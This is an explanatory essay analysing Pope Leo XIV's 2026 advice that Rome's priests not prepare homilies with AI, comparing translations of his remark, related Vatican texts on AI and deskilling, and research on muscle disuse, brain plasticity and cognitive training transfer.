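# Pope Leo XIV's "brain is a muscle" argument against AI-written homilies

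## What did Pope Leo XIV tell Rome's priests about AI and homilies?

On 19 February 2026 Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, asked the priests of Rome not to prepare their homilies with artificial intelligence (AI). A homily is the talk in which a Catholic priest or deacon explains the scripture readings during Mass. Leo did not name a product, but the software that can write a homily is generative AI, which includes chatbots and other programs that produce text or other content on request. He said that people have to exercise their intelligence, as they exercise their muscles, or they will lose it. He also said that a homily shares faith, which AI can never do.

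The muscle comparison is a claim about what happens to people who stop doing a certain kind of mental work. It can be tested, and it does not depend on any religious belief, so a teacher or a lawyer could apply it to their own writing. But Leo made the claim in passing, in a few spoken sentences, and journalists have since quoted it in several wordings, some much stronger than others.

### The meeting

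Leo met the priests in the Vatican's Paul VI Hall on the day after Ash Wednesday, the start of Lent, the season of penance before Easter. Hundreds of priests attended, according to Exaudi's *Pope Leo XIV exhorts the clergy of Rome* (2026), and it was his first Lenten meeting with them. According to Rome Reports' *What is the urgent priority for today?* (2026), the pope is also the bishop of Rome, so these priests answer to him as their local bishop. He first told them in a prepared address that parishes had to return to proclaiming the Gospel. A closed-door question-and-answer session followed.

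Cardinal Baldo Reina, who helps the pope run the diocese, explained that many priests had wanted to ask questions and that the organisers had grouped these into four, one for each age group. None of the four priests who spoke asked about AI. Francesco Melone, whom Leo had ordained the previous May, asked about work with young people. Giacomo Pavanello, whose parish has about 40,000 inhabitants, asked about current pastoral challenges. Romano De Angelis, a hospital chaplain, asked about friendship and jealousy among priests, and Tonino Panfili asked about priests who are old, ill or alone.

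The Vatican released the contents of the dialogue the next day, according to *Pope in dialogue with Rome's priests* (Cernuzio, 2026), an article for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026) provides a full English text. The Italian original followed on 6 March in the Holy See's official gazette, *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2026).

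Leo made his remark about homilies while answering Pavanello, who said religion was moving to the margins of life in large cities. Pavanello asked how priests could be effective in a "postmodern culture" without going back to outdated methods, and how they could encourage a new "inculturation", meaning the expression of the Gospel in a particular culture's terms. Most of Leo's reply was about getting to know one's parish. He said he had lived in Rome in three separate periods and found a different city each time, so a priest who moves to a new parish cannot assume that what worked in the old one will work again.

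He turned to AI and the internet only after that, describing them as a reality that reaches people whether they want it or not. He introduced his request about homilies with the word "Incidentally", then discussed prayer and the illusion that followers and likes on TikTok amount to passing on the Christian message.

Leo used the verb "invite", so he was giving advice rather than laying down a rule. He cited no research and described no AI-written homily that he had heard, so the remark should not be treated as a considered doctrine of the mind. He was not objecting to devices in general, since a moment later he mentioned that he keeps his breviary, the book of daily prayers that clergy recite, on his mobile phone.

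### The wording

In the Holy See Press Office's English text, Leo invites the priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". He says that "all the muscles in the body die if we do not use them" and that the brain also needs use, so intelligence "needs to be exercised a little so as not to lose this ability". He then adds, "But it takes much more than that", and turns to faith.

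Many readers read a different translation, from Cernuzio's article, which National Catholic Reporter and CTV News both repeated and credited to Vatican News. Its wording about muscles is very close to the official English. The larger difference is that Cernuzio left out "Incidentally", "your intelligence", "it takes much more than that", and Leo's description of what followed as "the most important part". He also replaced Leo's "but" with "Moreover". As a result, the news report seems to give Leo's two reasons equal weight, while in the full text he puts one well above the other.

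The Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda gave another version of the remark, based on accounts from people who were in the hall. Its report, *The Pope to Roman priests*, quotes Leo as saying that "the brain dies if we don't move it" and describes him as speaking "jokingly but not entirely".

There is even less evidence that Leo said "use our brains more". The phrase comes from an unnamed priest who attended the meeting and summarised it for ACI Stampa, an Italian Catholic news agency, as reported in *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026). The priest was paraphrasing, and no such phrase appears in either official text. He also recalled Leo saying that he "now sees and hears" priests using AI for homilies, but the transcript contains no such remark. In it, Leo speaks of a temptation and doesn't estimate how many priests give in to it.

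| Version | What dies without use | What needs exercise | How the point about faith begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acta Apostolicae Sedis (Italian original) | The muscles ("muoiono") | "la nostra intelligenza, la vostra intelligenza" | "Ma ci vuole molto di più" |
| Holy See Press Office (official English) | The muscles | "our intelligence, your intelligence" | "But it takes much more than that" |
| Cernuzio (Vatican News) | The muscles | "our intelligence" | "Moreover" |
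| L'Unione Sarda (accounts of people present) | The brain | The brain | No ranking of the two reasons |

Leo spoke of *preparing* homilies ("preparare"), whereas National Catholic Reporter and CTV News summarised him as warning against using AI to *write* them. Preparing a homily includes writing it, but also reading the scripture passages, deciding what to say about them and putting the thoughts in order. Leo did not say whether he would mind a priest asking a chatbot what a Greek word means, or asking it to criticise a draft he had written himself.

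### Two separate arguments

Leo gave his two reasons close together, but they are different kinds of claim. The exercise argument is that priests should prepare homilies themselves because people lose their intelligence if they don't exercise it. The faith argument is that a homily shares faith, which AI can never do.

The exercise argument is about gradual harm to the preacher. A priest who used a chatbot once, in a week with three funerals, would hardly be less intelligent the week after. The faith argument is about what the congregation receives, so it applies even the first time a priest uses AI. If priests who had relied on AI for ten years could preach just as well without it, that would seriously weaken the exercise argument but not affect the faith argument. A priest might also reject the faith argument, perhaps because he sincerely believes every line of the draft he reads out, and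 still worry about what the habit is doing to his mind.

Leo clearly gave more weight to the argument from faith than to the one about exercising the brain. He said a homily takes "much more" than an exercised intelligence, and that the important thing is that parishioners want to see the priest's own faith and his "experience of having known and loved Jesus Christ". He tied this to Pavanello's question by speaking of a service that fits the particular place and parish. Disproving the exercise argument would therefore not disprove Leo's advice, which rests mainly on the faith argument and would have to be judged separately on that.

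Leo returned to the subject of the idle mind in his answer to De Angelis, this time without mentioning AI. He described a group of priests in Chicago who had agreed on the day of their ordination to meet every month, and who were still meeting when one of them was 93. They spent part of each meeting discussing an article, which they took turns to choose and send round in advance. Leo said that study must be "permanent and continuous" in a priest's life, and he recalled a priest who had told him, "I haven't opened a book since I left the seminary". Leo thought this was sad, including for the man's parishioners, "who have to listen to God knows what".

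That priest had stopped studying without using any software. The story suggests that Leo is troubled by priests giving up lifelong study, and that he sees AI as a new and convenient way to do it. It also shows that parishioners lose something when a priest stops studying, while the remark about muscles mentions only the priest's loss.

### The exercise argument in five steps

Leo's few sentences do not amount to a complete argument. To get from the muscles to the conclusion that priests should prepare homilies themselves, one has to accept all of the following:

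1. Mental abilities decline when people stop using them.
2. Preparing homilies exercises those abilities.
3. A priest who prepares homilies with AI no longer gets that exercise.
4. Nothing else he does replaces it.
5. The resulting loss matters.

Leo states only the first step outright, and he supports it with a comparison rather than evidence. Researchers study a narrower form of the same idea called skill decay, the measured decline of a trained skill over a period without practice. No machine has to be involved, since someone who learns first aid and never uses it may do worse on a test a year later.

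He assumes the second step, that composing a homily is hard mental work, without arguing for it. That may well be true for a priest who writes a new homily each week. But a priest who reuses his homilies from the last lectionary cycle, or has always borrowed from printed collections, already gets much less mental exercise from preparing them, so he would lose less by using AI.

Leo leaves the third step unstated, and its plausibility depends on how a priest uses the software. Psychologists call the use of an external aid, such as a list or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task "cognitive offloading." A priest who reads out a homily written by a chatbot has offloaded nearly all of that work. One who writes his own draft and then asks a chatbot for objections may think harder than he would have alone. Leo's word "prepare" covers both priests, but the exercise argument applies only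 to the first.

Nothing in the dialogue supports the fourth step, and some of what Leo said counts against it. He urged priests to study, to read and discuss articles with friends, to pray attentively, to work out what their parish needs and to accompany people in difficulty. All of that takes thought, so a priest who ignored only the sentence about AI and followed the rest of Leo's advice would still be using his mind. The fourth step would need the further claim that preparing a homily trains something these other activities do not.

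Leo partly states the fifth step. He assumes that the loss would be bad when he says "so as not to lose", and the story of the unopened books gives a reason, which is that a congregation suffers when its priest stops learning.

Leo's verb "lose" limits his argument to people who already have the skill. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. An example would be a sixty-year-old parish priest who once wrote good homilies and finds, after some years with a chatbot, that he no longer can. A seminarian who has used AI for every practice homily would instead be a case of never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Leo's audience included many of the diocese's youngest priests, whom he had singled out in his address, and never-skilling may be the more relevant danger for the least experienced of them. His exercise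 argument covers them only if abilities also fail to form without exercise, a premise he did not state.

### How much does Leo claim?

The five steps can be read as a strong claim or a modest one. The strong claim, which is close to what L'Unione Sarda reported, is that intelligence itself dies when people do not use it. The modest claim is that a particular ability weakens, such as turning a passage of scripture into ten minutes of clear speech.

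The Italian text counts against the strong reading. Grammatically, only the muscles die, and Leo says that priests must exercise their intelligence "un po'" ("a little"), which is too mild a phrase for a warning about the death of the mind. But the text does not fully support the modest reading either. "Questa capacità" ("this ability") most naturally refers to intelligence in general rather than to the craft of preaching, and Leo speaks of losing it, not of its growing weaker. The modest reading is best regarded as a charitable reconstruction that keeps the most plausible part of his remark and drops an exaggeration he may have meant half as a joke.

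The argument faces a different difficulty on each reading. If a priest's intelligence as a whole is at stake, hardly anyone will ask why the loss matters, but one would have to believe that his intelligence depends on writing homilies, and that visiting the sick, running a parish council and reading theology could not keep it going. If only his ability to compose homilies is at stake, it is much easier to accept that he will lose it without practice, since little else in his week is quite like composing a homily. But "his intelligence will die" then no longer explains why he should mind the loss. The argument needs another reason why a preacher should be able to do this work himself when a machine can keep doing it for him, and the muscle comparison does not provide one.

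## What else have Leo and the Vatican said about AI and the effort of thinking?

Leo's remark to the priests of Rome was one of several warnings that people who let AI think for them may get worse at thinking. The Vatican had published such a warning before he became pope. Leo raised the subject at least three times in the three months before he met the priests, and again in his first encyclical three months afterwards. The written texts are a better guide to his view than his brief spoken advice, because he had time to choose the words.

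### Skills at work and in school

The earliest of these texts is *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to the magazine Commonweal, the Vatican's doctrine department and its culture and education department issued the note jointly, with the approval of Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor.

The note discusses both workers and students. On workers, the Vatican grants that AI can increase their expertise and free them for more innovative tasks. But it warns that AI often forces people to adapt to the speed of machines, which "can paradoxically deskill workers" and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. Having to keep up can also wear down their inventiveness and sense of agency.

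The passage on work is a poor parallel to the exercise argument, because a priest chooses for himself whether to prepare a homily with a chatbot. The worker's employer made that choice for him by rebuilding the job around a machine. The worker may also keep his skill for a while after the job no longer requires it.

The passage on students is much closer to Leo's argument. The Vatican warns that extensive use of AI could make students more reliant on technology and erode their "ability to perform some skills independently". It adds that many AI systems simply supply answers instead of prompting students to find them or to write for themselves. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has skipped the same work as a priest who reads out a chatbot's homily. But the student is usually still learning to write, so much of what the Vatican fears in schools is never-skilling, or failing to learn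 a skill in the first place.

On 21 November 2025, Leo spoke by video link to 16,000 teenagers at the National Catholic Youth Conference in Indianapolis. Micah Alcisto, a student from Honolulu, admitted to using programs like ChatGPT to write essays, according to Religion News Service's *AI, partisanship and friendship* (2025), and asked how young people should approach AI. Leo told the audience not to ask AI to do their homework. Catholic News Service's *Pope tells U.S. high school students their voice, ideas, faith matter* (2025) has the fullest version of his advice. He wanted them to be able to think, create, act on their own and form authentic friendships even if AI "disappeared tomorrow".

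This test is more useful than the muscle comparison because it defines what would count as harm. A student could use AI every day and still pass if he could manage without it. Researchers measure much the same thing when they study unassisted performance, which is how well someone does a task without AI. A priest would pass if he could write a decent homily for next Sunday without the chatbot. He might have to try it to find out, since someone who agrees with every line of a draft may wrongly think he could have written it.

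Like the muscle comparison, the test gives no reason to keep an ability that software can go on supplying. Leo could appeal to teenagers' development, and he told them to be careful that AI did not limit their "true human growth". That reason is harder to apply to a sixty-year-old priest. Catholic News Agency's *How can AI serve the common good and not just the powerful?* (2025) reports that two weeks later he told a meeting of Catholic research universities and a papal foundation that AI affects critical thinking, discernment, learning and relationships.

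### The effort of thinking

The closest written parallel to the exercise argument is Leo's message *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, dated 24 January 2026, less than four weeks before he met the priests. He wrote it for the World Day of Social Communications, the Church's annual day on the media, and headed one section "Do not renounce your ability to think".

He warns that people may trust AI naively, as an all-knowing "friend" or "oracle", and that this can erode their ability to think analytically and creatively. He also warns against choosing to "evade the effort of thinking for ourselves" and settling for what the machine has compiled, which he writes "threatens to diminish our cognitive, emotional and communication skills" in the long run. The second warning makes the same argument as his muscle comparison, but he addresses it to everyone, not only to preachers.

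Leo also explains why the loss would matter, which he did not do when he spoke about muscles. He writes that surrendering our mental capacities to machines would mean "burying the talents we have been given". This alludes to the Gospel parable of a servant who buries the money his master entrusted to him instead of using it. On this view, people ought to use their abilities even when a machine could produce the same result. Someone who does not believe God gave us our talents would need a different reason.

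In a homily on 27 October 2025, Leo had already told students of Rome's pontifical universities that Catholic education should overcome "intellectual laziness" and so defeat "spiritual atrophy", as Wooden reported in *Catholic universities must promote growth in faith, knowledge, pope says*. He was criticising narrow specialisation.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), gave a longer account of what people might lose. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on the industrial revolution, according to Omnes' *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026), and presented it ten days later.

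In paragraph 100, on private use, Leo writes that quick access to information and complex analyses makes life easier. He adds that it can also encourage people to rely too much on AI and look for ready-made answers, and that it can "weaken personal creativity and judgment".

Leo argues in paragraphs 139 and 140, on education, that digital media make people bored and apathetic about the effort of seeking the truth, and that quick answers and summaries "risk extinguishing the desire to ask questions". The muscle comparison leaves out this desire, which someone could lose while keeping every skill. A priest might still be able to work out what a difficult parable means but no longer wonder about it, because a passable explanation is always seconds away. In that case, he would lose his curiosity first, and might lose the skill as a result.

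Leo explains why speed is a problem by citing the Seventh Letter, which is attributed to Plato, though scholars dispute its authorship. In his paraphrase, people learn the deepest things only after much time and effort, by discussing them with others and striking ideas and experiences together like flint until a spark of understanding catches. If that is right, reading a summary cannot replace the discussion, because the understanding comes from taking part in it.

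The passage supports only part of the exercise argument. It is about how people come to understand something, so it is more relevant to never-skilling than to the loss of a skill they already have. Plato is also describing conversation, as when the Chicago priests met every month to discuss an article, and a priest writing alone is not doing that. A chatbot can raise objections too, and a person might learn from arguing with one even if, as Leo writes elsewhere in the encyclical, AI systems "do not understand what they produce".

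In paragraph 146, on schools, Leo fears that an endless flow of information will replace "the essential exercise of research, reflection and discernment", so that people know many things but cannot connect them. He recommends silence, in-depth study and reading. AI is at most one cause of this problem, which could arise from search engines or a crowded curriculum.

On work, Leo quotes the Vatican's 2025 warning about deskilling in paragraph 150 and asks for systems designed around people as well as performance. A few paragraphs later, he considers a society in which only a small fraction of people have jobs. The rest would suffer from forced inactivity and "the absence of daily tasks and stimuli". They could suffer this harm without using AI themselves.

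### After the encyclical

Leo has kept returning to the subject since May, mostly when speaking about education. At the presentation of the encyclical, he gave a political reason for concern, saying that "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*).

His most direct statement since then came on 3 June, when he received the heads of Catholic colleges and universities in the United States. In *Audience with a delegation from the Association of Catholic Colleges and Universities*, Leo XIV (2026) asked that students learn to "engage positively with new technologies" while developing their capacities to reason, think critically and commit knowledge to memory. He also said that AI makes students' work increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that teachers must adapt their methods even when this means more work. A good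 essay or homily is no longer good evidence that the person who submits or delivers it can write one, so a parish might not notice if its priest was losing the skill.

On 8 October Leo told students of the pontifical universities that the mind "must not simply compile data", which an algorithm now does faster. It must also recall lived experiences, whose depths of meaning only the human soul can recognise, according to The Tablet's *Fostering Critical Thinking at Catholic Universities Can Counter ‘False Teachers,’ Pope Says* (2026). Unlike the argument about exercise, this one concerns thinking that he believes a machine cannot do at all, so it is closer to what he told the priests about sharing their own experience of Christ.

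In Montevideo on 7 November, Leo said that attention was becoming harder in a distracted world and asked schools and universities to contribute to the "wise use" of AI, according to InfoVaticana's *Pope Leo XIV calls on the Catholic University of Uruguay to educate* (2026).

Leo's other recent remarks on AI had little to do with mental effort. When journalists asked him on 28 September whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said he was not in "panic mode" but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously (Mares, *Pope Leo XIV says he’s not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*, 2026). A month later he offered AI scientists five considerations, including that machines are tools and that people must never delegate certain decisions. As Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* describes them, none of the five was about weakened thinking.

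### How much would people lose?

In their formal texts, the Vatican and Leo describe abilities weakening rather than dying, and nearly every warning includes "can", "could" or "risk".

| Text, and whom it concerns | What weakens | How | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican, 2025: workers | Job skills, agency, inventiveness | Jobs built around the pace of machines | "can paradoxically deskill" |
| Vatican, 2025: students | Doing some skills independently | Extensive use of AI | "could lead to", "eroding" |
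| Leo XIV, January 2026: everyone | Cognitive, emotional and communication skills | Evading the effort of thinking | "threatens to diminish" |
| Leo's remark, February 2026: priests | Intelligence | Not exercising it | Muscles "die"; "lose this ability" |
| Leo XIV, May 2026: private users | Creativity and judgment | Ease and ready-made answers | "can", "weaken" |
| Leo XIV, May 2026: learners | The desire to ask questions | Fast answers and summaries | "risk extinguishing" |

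Leo's word "extinguishing" is as strong as anything he said about muscles, but he applies it to a desire and calls it a risk. The written warnings from Leo and the Vatican also concern "extensive" use, "excessive" reliance and "unquestioning" trust, so they hardly apply to a priest who occasionally checks a date with a chatbot.

This makes it more likely that Leo exaggerated in February and that his considered view is the milder one. The formal texts describe a smaller loss, but still a loss of broad abilities such as judgment, creativity and analytical thought. Only the Vatican's phrase "some skills" comes close to the narrow claim that a priest would get worse at composing homilies. Evidence that people lose one particular skill would therefore only partly support Leo's written warnings.

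### The uses Leo accepts

In the encyclical, Leo calls AI "a valuable tool" with benefits in many fields, and writes that people should neither demonise nor idolise it. He would like machines to relieve people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous work. He thinks technology can help people who care for others to anticipate and organise things, and he wants teachers to help students use it critically and creatively. In the January message, he accepts AI as an aid in managing communication tasks and calls for AI literacy at every level of education. The Vatican's 2025 note allows for AI to give students tailored support and immediate feedback within an existing relationship with a teacher.

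Leo never states a general rule for telling good uses of AI from bad ones, but his examples suggest one. He welcomes help with work that people do only for its result, and objects when the effort is part of the point. Homework belongs to the second group, because teachers assign it for what students learn by doing it. A homily is harder to place, since the priest writes it for his congregation and any benefit to his own mind is a by-product. To object to AI-written homilies, Leo has to either treat the preparation as valuable in itself or rely on the faith argument.

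### What evidence do the texts cite?

None of the passages that warn of weakened thinking cites a study that measured people's thinking after they used AI. The encyclical's only source on deskilling at work is the Vatican's 2025 note, which refers to a 2019 speech by Francis and his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. The note's discussion of the erosion of students' skills refers to another text by Francis from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

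The most relevant source in the note is a 2023 guide by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. The Vatican quotes the guide's report that some experts describe generating text with AI as "writing without thinking", which is a description rather than a finding. In the same passage, UNESCO asks whether people could leave basic thinking to AI and concentrate on higher-order thinking, and a defender of AI could answer yes. The note then cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning from the 1950s that people could become slaves of their own know-how.

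The evidence Leo mentions in his own texts is about other things. In the January message, he mentions "abundant evidence" that social media algorithms reward quick emotions over reflection, but the only footnote is to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, on human beings as the image of God. In the encyclical, he refers to psychological and psychiatric literature on children's early use of devices and social media, without naming a study. He cites nothing for the claim that AI can weaken creativity and judgment, and only Plato in the paragraph on the desire to ask questions. For the claim that people know many things but cannot connect them, he cites reports from "many educators."

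Leo writes that he did not intend to survey the extensive literature on AI, and a work of moral teaching does not need to. His authority as pope may persuade Catholics that they have a duty to develop their minds, but whether using a chatbot weakens their minds is a question for psychologists and neuroscientists.

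## Does an unused brain weaken as an unused muscle does?

Leo's argument starts from the claim that mental abilities decline when people stop using them, and he supported this only by comparing the mind with muscles. Muscles do weaken without use, although they don't die. Brains also change when people stop doing something, sometimes within two days. But in both cases people mainly lose the particular strength or ability they have stopped using. A priest who no longer writes homilies therefore has some reason to worry about his preaching, but much less reason to worry about his general intelligence.

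### What happens to unused muscles

The body constantly breaks down muscle protein and builds new protein to replace it. In a healthy adult who moves about normally, the two processes balance. When someone stops using a muscle, the body no longer replaces all the protein it breaks down, and the muscle shrinks. Deane, Piasecki and Atherton (2024), in *Skeletal muscle immobilisation-induced atrophy*, reviewed research on healthy people and concluded that the main cause is that the body builds protein more slowly. The rate of building falls by 30% to 60%, while breakdown stays the same or falls by less.

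Researchers study muscle disuse by asking healthy volunteers to stay in bed or wear a cast or brace. In one study that Deane and colleagues describe, a week in bed shrank the cross-section of the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh, by 3.2% and reduced its strength by 8%. After a week with one leg immobilised, the losses were about 5% in cross-section and 6% in strength. People who keep walking but take far fewer steps lose muscle too, typically 2.5% to 4% of the lean tissue in their legs within a week or two.

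Unused muscles shrink fastest at the start of disuse. According to *The time course of disuse muscle atrophy of the lower limb*, the quadriceps of healthy volunteers lose an average of 0.46% of their volume a day over the first two weeks, but 0.33% a day over four weeks. The loss also varies by muscle. In 14 days of disuse, the calf muscles lose about 7% of their volume, while the muscles that lift the foot lose less than 2%.

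Strength usually returns once people start moving again. Lim, McKendry and colleagues (2023), in *Fortetropin supplementation prevents the rise in circulating myostatin*, put a brace on one leg of each of 24 young men for two weeks, and the strength of that leg fell by 19%. The men then went back to their usual routine without training. Two weeks later they had regained their strength, though their thigh muscles, which had shrunk by 8%, were still smaller than before. Older adults lose muscle sooner than young adults when they stay in bed, but in the studies that *The Aging Muscle in Experimental Bed Rest* covers, rehabilitation programmes of two to eight weeks restored what they had lost.

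Leo exaggerated when he said that unused muscles die. They shrink and weaken, and in healthy people they usually recover. If minds worked the same way, a priest who stopped using a chatbot could expect to regain much of the ability he had lost, which makes the comparison less alarming than Leo's wording.

Muscle loss is also local. *Daily blood flow restriction does not preserve muscle mass and strength* reported on 12 young men who spent 14 days in bed. Their leg strength fell by 6% to 10% and was back to normal when the researchers tested them again about six weeks later. Their grip did not weaken, presumably because they had kept using their hands. If the brain weakened in the same way, a priest who stopped composing homilies would get worse at composing them but keep the abilities he still used every day. Leo instead treated intelligence as a single thing.

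### What happens in the brain when an arm is in a cast

Part of the weakness that follows disuse may come from the brain. *Quantifying the Toll of Disuse* (Cuyul-Vásquez, Ponce-Fuentes and colleagues, 2025) combined studies in which healthy adults had an arm immobilised. Participants lost roughly 3% of their muscle in about three weeks, and 18% of their strength in slightly less time. The researchers rate this evidence as very uncertain, because many of the studies were weak and their results varied widely. Still, if strength depended only on muscle size, a 3% loss of muscle should not cause an 18% loss of strength.

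Seo, Clouette and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in brain functional connectivity and muscle strength*, looked for the missing cause of weakness in 12 young women who each wore an elbow brace and sling for 14 days. Their elbow-bending strength fell by 21%, although the muscles that bend the elbow did not shrink significantly. Brain scans showed changes in regions that plan movements and detect errors. The changes were in functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, did not get measurably thinner. But the women could still activate their biceps about as fully as before, so it is not clear that the brain changes caused the weakness.

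The most detailed evidence comes from scientists who put their own arms in casts. In 2015 the neurologist Nico Dosenbach wore a cast on his uninjured right arm, from his fingertips to just below his shoulder, for two weeks. Washington University in St. Louis' *Previously undetected brain pulses may help circuits survive disuse, injury* (2020) describes how he lay still in a scanner for 30 minutes every day during those two weeks, the two weeks before and the two weeks after. Two other scientists later repeated the experiment on themselves. Dillan Newbold, Dosenbach and their colleagues published the results in the journal *Neuron* in 2020.

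Within 48 hours, activity in the part of the brain that controls the arm no longer kept in step with the rest of the movement system. Chauvin, Newbold and colleagues (2025) analysed the same three people again in *Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen*. Before the cast, activity in the left and right motor areas for the arm was strongly correlated. During the two weeks, the correlation fell by 0.23 to 0.86, depending on the person, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

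Other connections became stronger, linking the disused area more closely to a network that helps people start and control deliberate actions, and to two structures deep in the brain, the thalamus and the putamen. Large bursts of spontaneous activity also appeared in the disused area between 12 and 48 hours after the cast went on, and stopped after it came off. Newbold thinks these bursts may protect the brain from "completely disengaging" when a person stops using part of the body. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest that the bursts help maintain the disused circuits, though they call this speculation. If they are right, a muscle that simply wastes away is a poor comparison, because the brain actively preserves some of what a person isn't using.

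When the casts came off after two weeks, the three scientists' grip was 27%, 39% and 42% weaker than before, but it returned to normal within a week, and the connections in the cortex returned to normal within two weeks. On the first day, the scientists still favoured the arm that had been free, even though the fine coordination of the other arm was unimpaired. Coordination is probably more relevant than strength to concerns about losing a skill like preaching, since it depends on what the brain has learned as well as on muscle.

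Three people is a very small sample, although the researchers had more than 20 hours of recordings for each and saw much the same pattern in all three. The changes were also specific to the arm. *Brain activity is not only for thinking* points out that the cast did not restrict the leg or the face, and that the brain's overall pattern of connections stayed largely the same.

The cast experiment therefore shows that the brain can respond to disuse within days, but the comparison with a priest who uses a chatbot is weak. A cast makes it physically difficult to use an arm, whereas the priest can still use his mind in other ways. He may even use the time he saves to practise something else. Dosenbach, who had to learn to change a nappy with one hand while wearing the cast, found that his left hand got stronger. The experiment also tested only movement, so it does not show whether the circuits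 people use to interpret a text or build an argument would respond in the same way.

### London's taxi drivers

Evidence about heavy use of the brain comes from London taxi drivers. To get a licence, they have to learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, along with thousands of places of interest. Drivers call this "the Knowledge", and learning it typically takes three to four years.

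Researchers had already scanned qualified taxi drivers and found that they had more grey matter than other people at the back of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, and less at the front. The differences were related to how long someone had been driving, which suggested that experience had caused them, rather than that people with unusual brains were more likely to become taxi drivers. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire then studied trainees and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*.

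This supports the general idea that what people do with their brains changes them, but the drivers did not have better memories in every respect. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, taxi drivers were better than other people at judging which of two London landmarks was closer to a third, but worse at learning pairs of words, whether they had to recall them immediately or after a delay. The front of the hippocampus was also smaller in drivers with more years on the road.

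The drivers seem to have become very good at remembering streets, and possibly worse at another kind of remembering. If memory were like one large muscle, their years of memorising streets should also have helped them remember a short list of words. A priest who has written weekly homilies for forty years may likewise be unusually quick to find the point of a parable, but no better than anyone else at remembering everyday things.

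### Does mental exercise carry over to other tasks?

Psychologists use "transfer" to mean how much practice at one task improves performance at another. Teachers used to defend Latin and geometry partly by saying that they trained the mind in general, and Leo's argument that writing homilies maintains a priest's intelligence depends on a similar assumption. If practice does not transfer, writing homilies mainly exercises the ability to write them, and perhaps a few closely related abilities.

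Most evidence from training programmes is discouraging. Gross, Rebok and Boot wrote in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that cognitive training "usually fails to demonstrate transfer" to unpractised abilities or to everyday life. Gross and Rebok have worked on one of the largest trials of training for older people, so they had no obvious motive to play down its benefits. *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia*, an earlier review, reached much the same conclusion about programmes for older adults. When people improved, the gains were often modest, sometimes faded, and did not extend beyond the trained skill.

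The trial that Gross and Rebok worked on is called ACTIVE, short for Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly. It recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999, and the researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

- The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and other verbal material.
- The reasoning group practised problems that involved finding the pattern in a series.
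- The speed group practised picking out information on a computer screen, which became more complex and appeared for shorter and shorter times as they improved.
- The control group had no training.

The three training groups had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The researchers then randomly picked some of the people who had completed at least eight sessions for "booster" training, with up to four more sessions about one year after the start and another four about three years after it.

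People clearly improved at what they had practised. *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) repeats the earlier finding that 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group made reliable gains in their own skill straight after training. The speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage in those skills ten years later. There were also some signs that the training transferred to everyday life. After ten years, trained participants reported less difficulty with everyday tasks than the control group did, and people in the speed group had caused fewer car accidents six years after the start. So transfer can happen, particularly when the everyday task resembles the training, somewhat as spotting a cyclist resembles spotting things quickly on a screen.

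Coe and colleagues then looked for a much broader benefit. They used 20 years of records from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, to count how many of 2,021 of the participants were diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia.

| Group | Received a diagnosis | Rate compared with the control group (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 239 of 491 (49%) | – |
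| Memory | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed, with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed, finished training, no boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

A figure of 0.75 means people received diagnoses at three quarters of the control group's rate, after adjustment for things like age and health. A range that includes 1 means the training may have made no difference. By that standard, none of the three kinds of training had a clear effect overall, but the people who had both speed training and boosters did significantly better than the control group.

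Some statisticians doubt even that result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Baptiste Leurent of University College London argued that the only valid randomised comparisons were between each whole training group and the control group, and that none of these found a significant difference. The booster groups included only people who had completed most of their first sessions, who were probably healthier from the start. The researchers also compared six subgroups with the control group without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one subgroup could have appeared to benefit by chance.

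The trial's figures support Leurent's point about health. Among people in the training groups who did not complete eight sessions, 52% later received a diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who did. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since people who completed the speed training and had no boosters did no better than the control group. The fairest test of the boosters compares people who got them with equally eligible people who did not, because the researchers chose at random who among them got boosters. In the speed group, those with boosters received diagnoses at 0.81 times the rate of those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.00, so the result is borderline statistically significant. The effect may be real, but another trial would have to confirm it. One member of the research team owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

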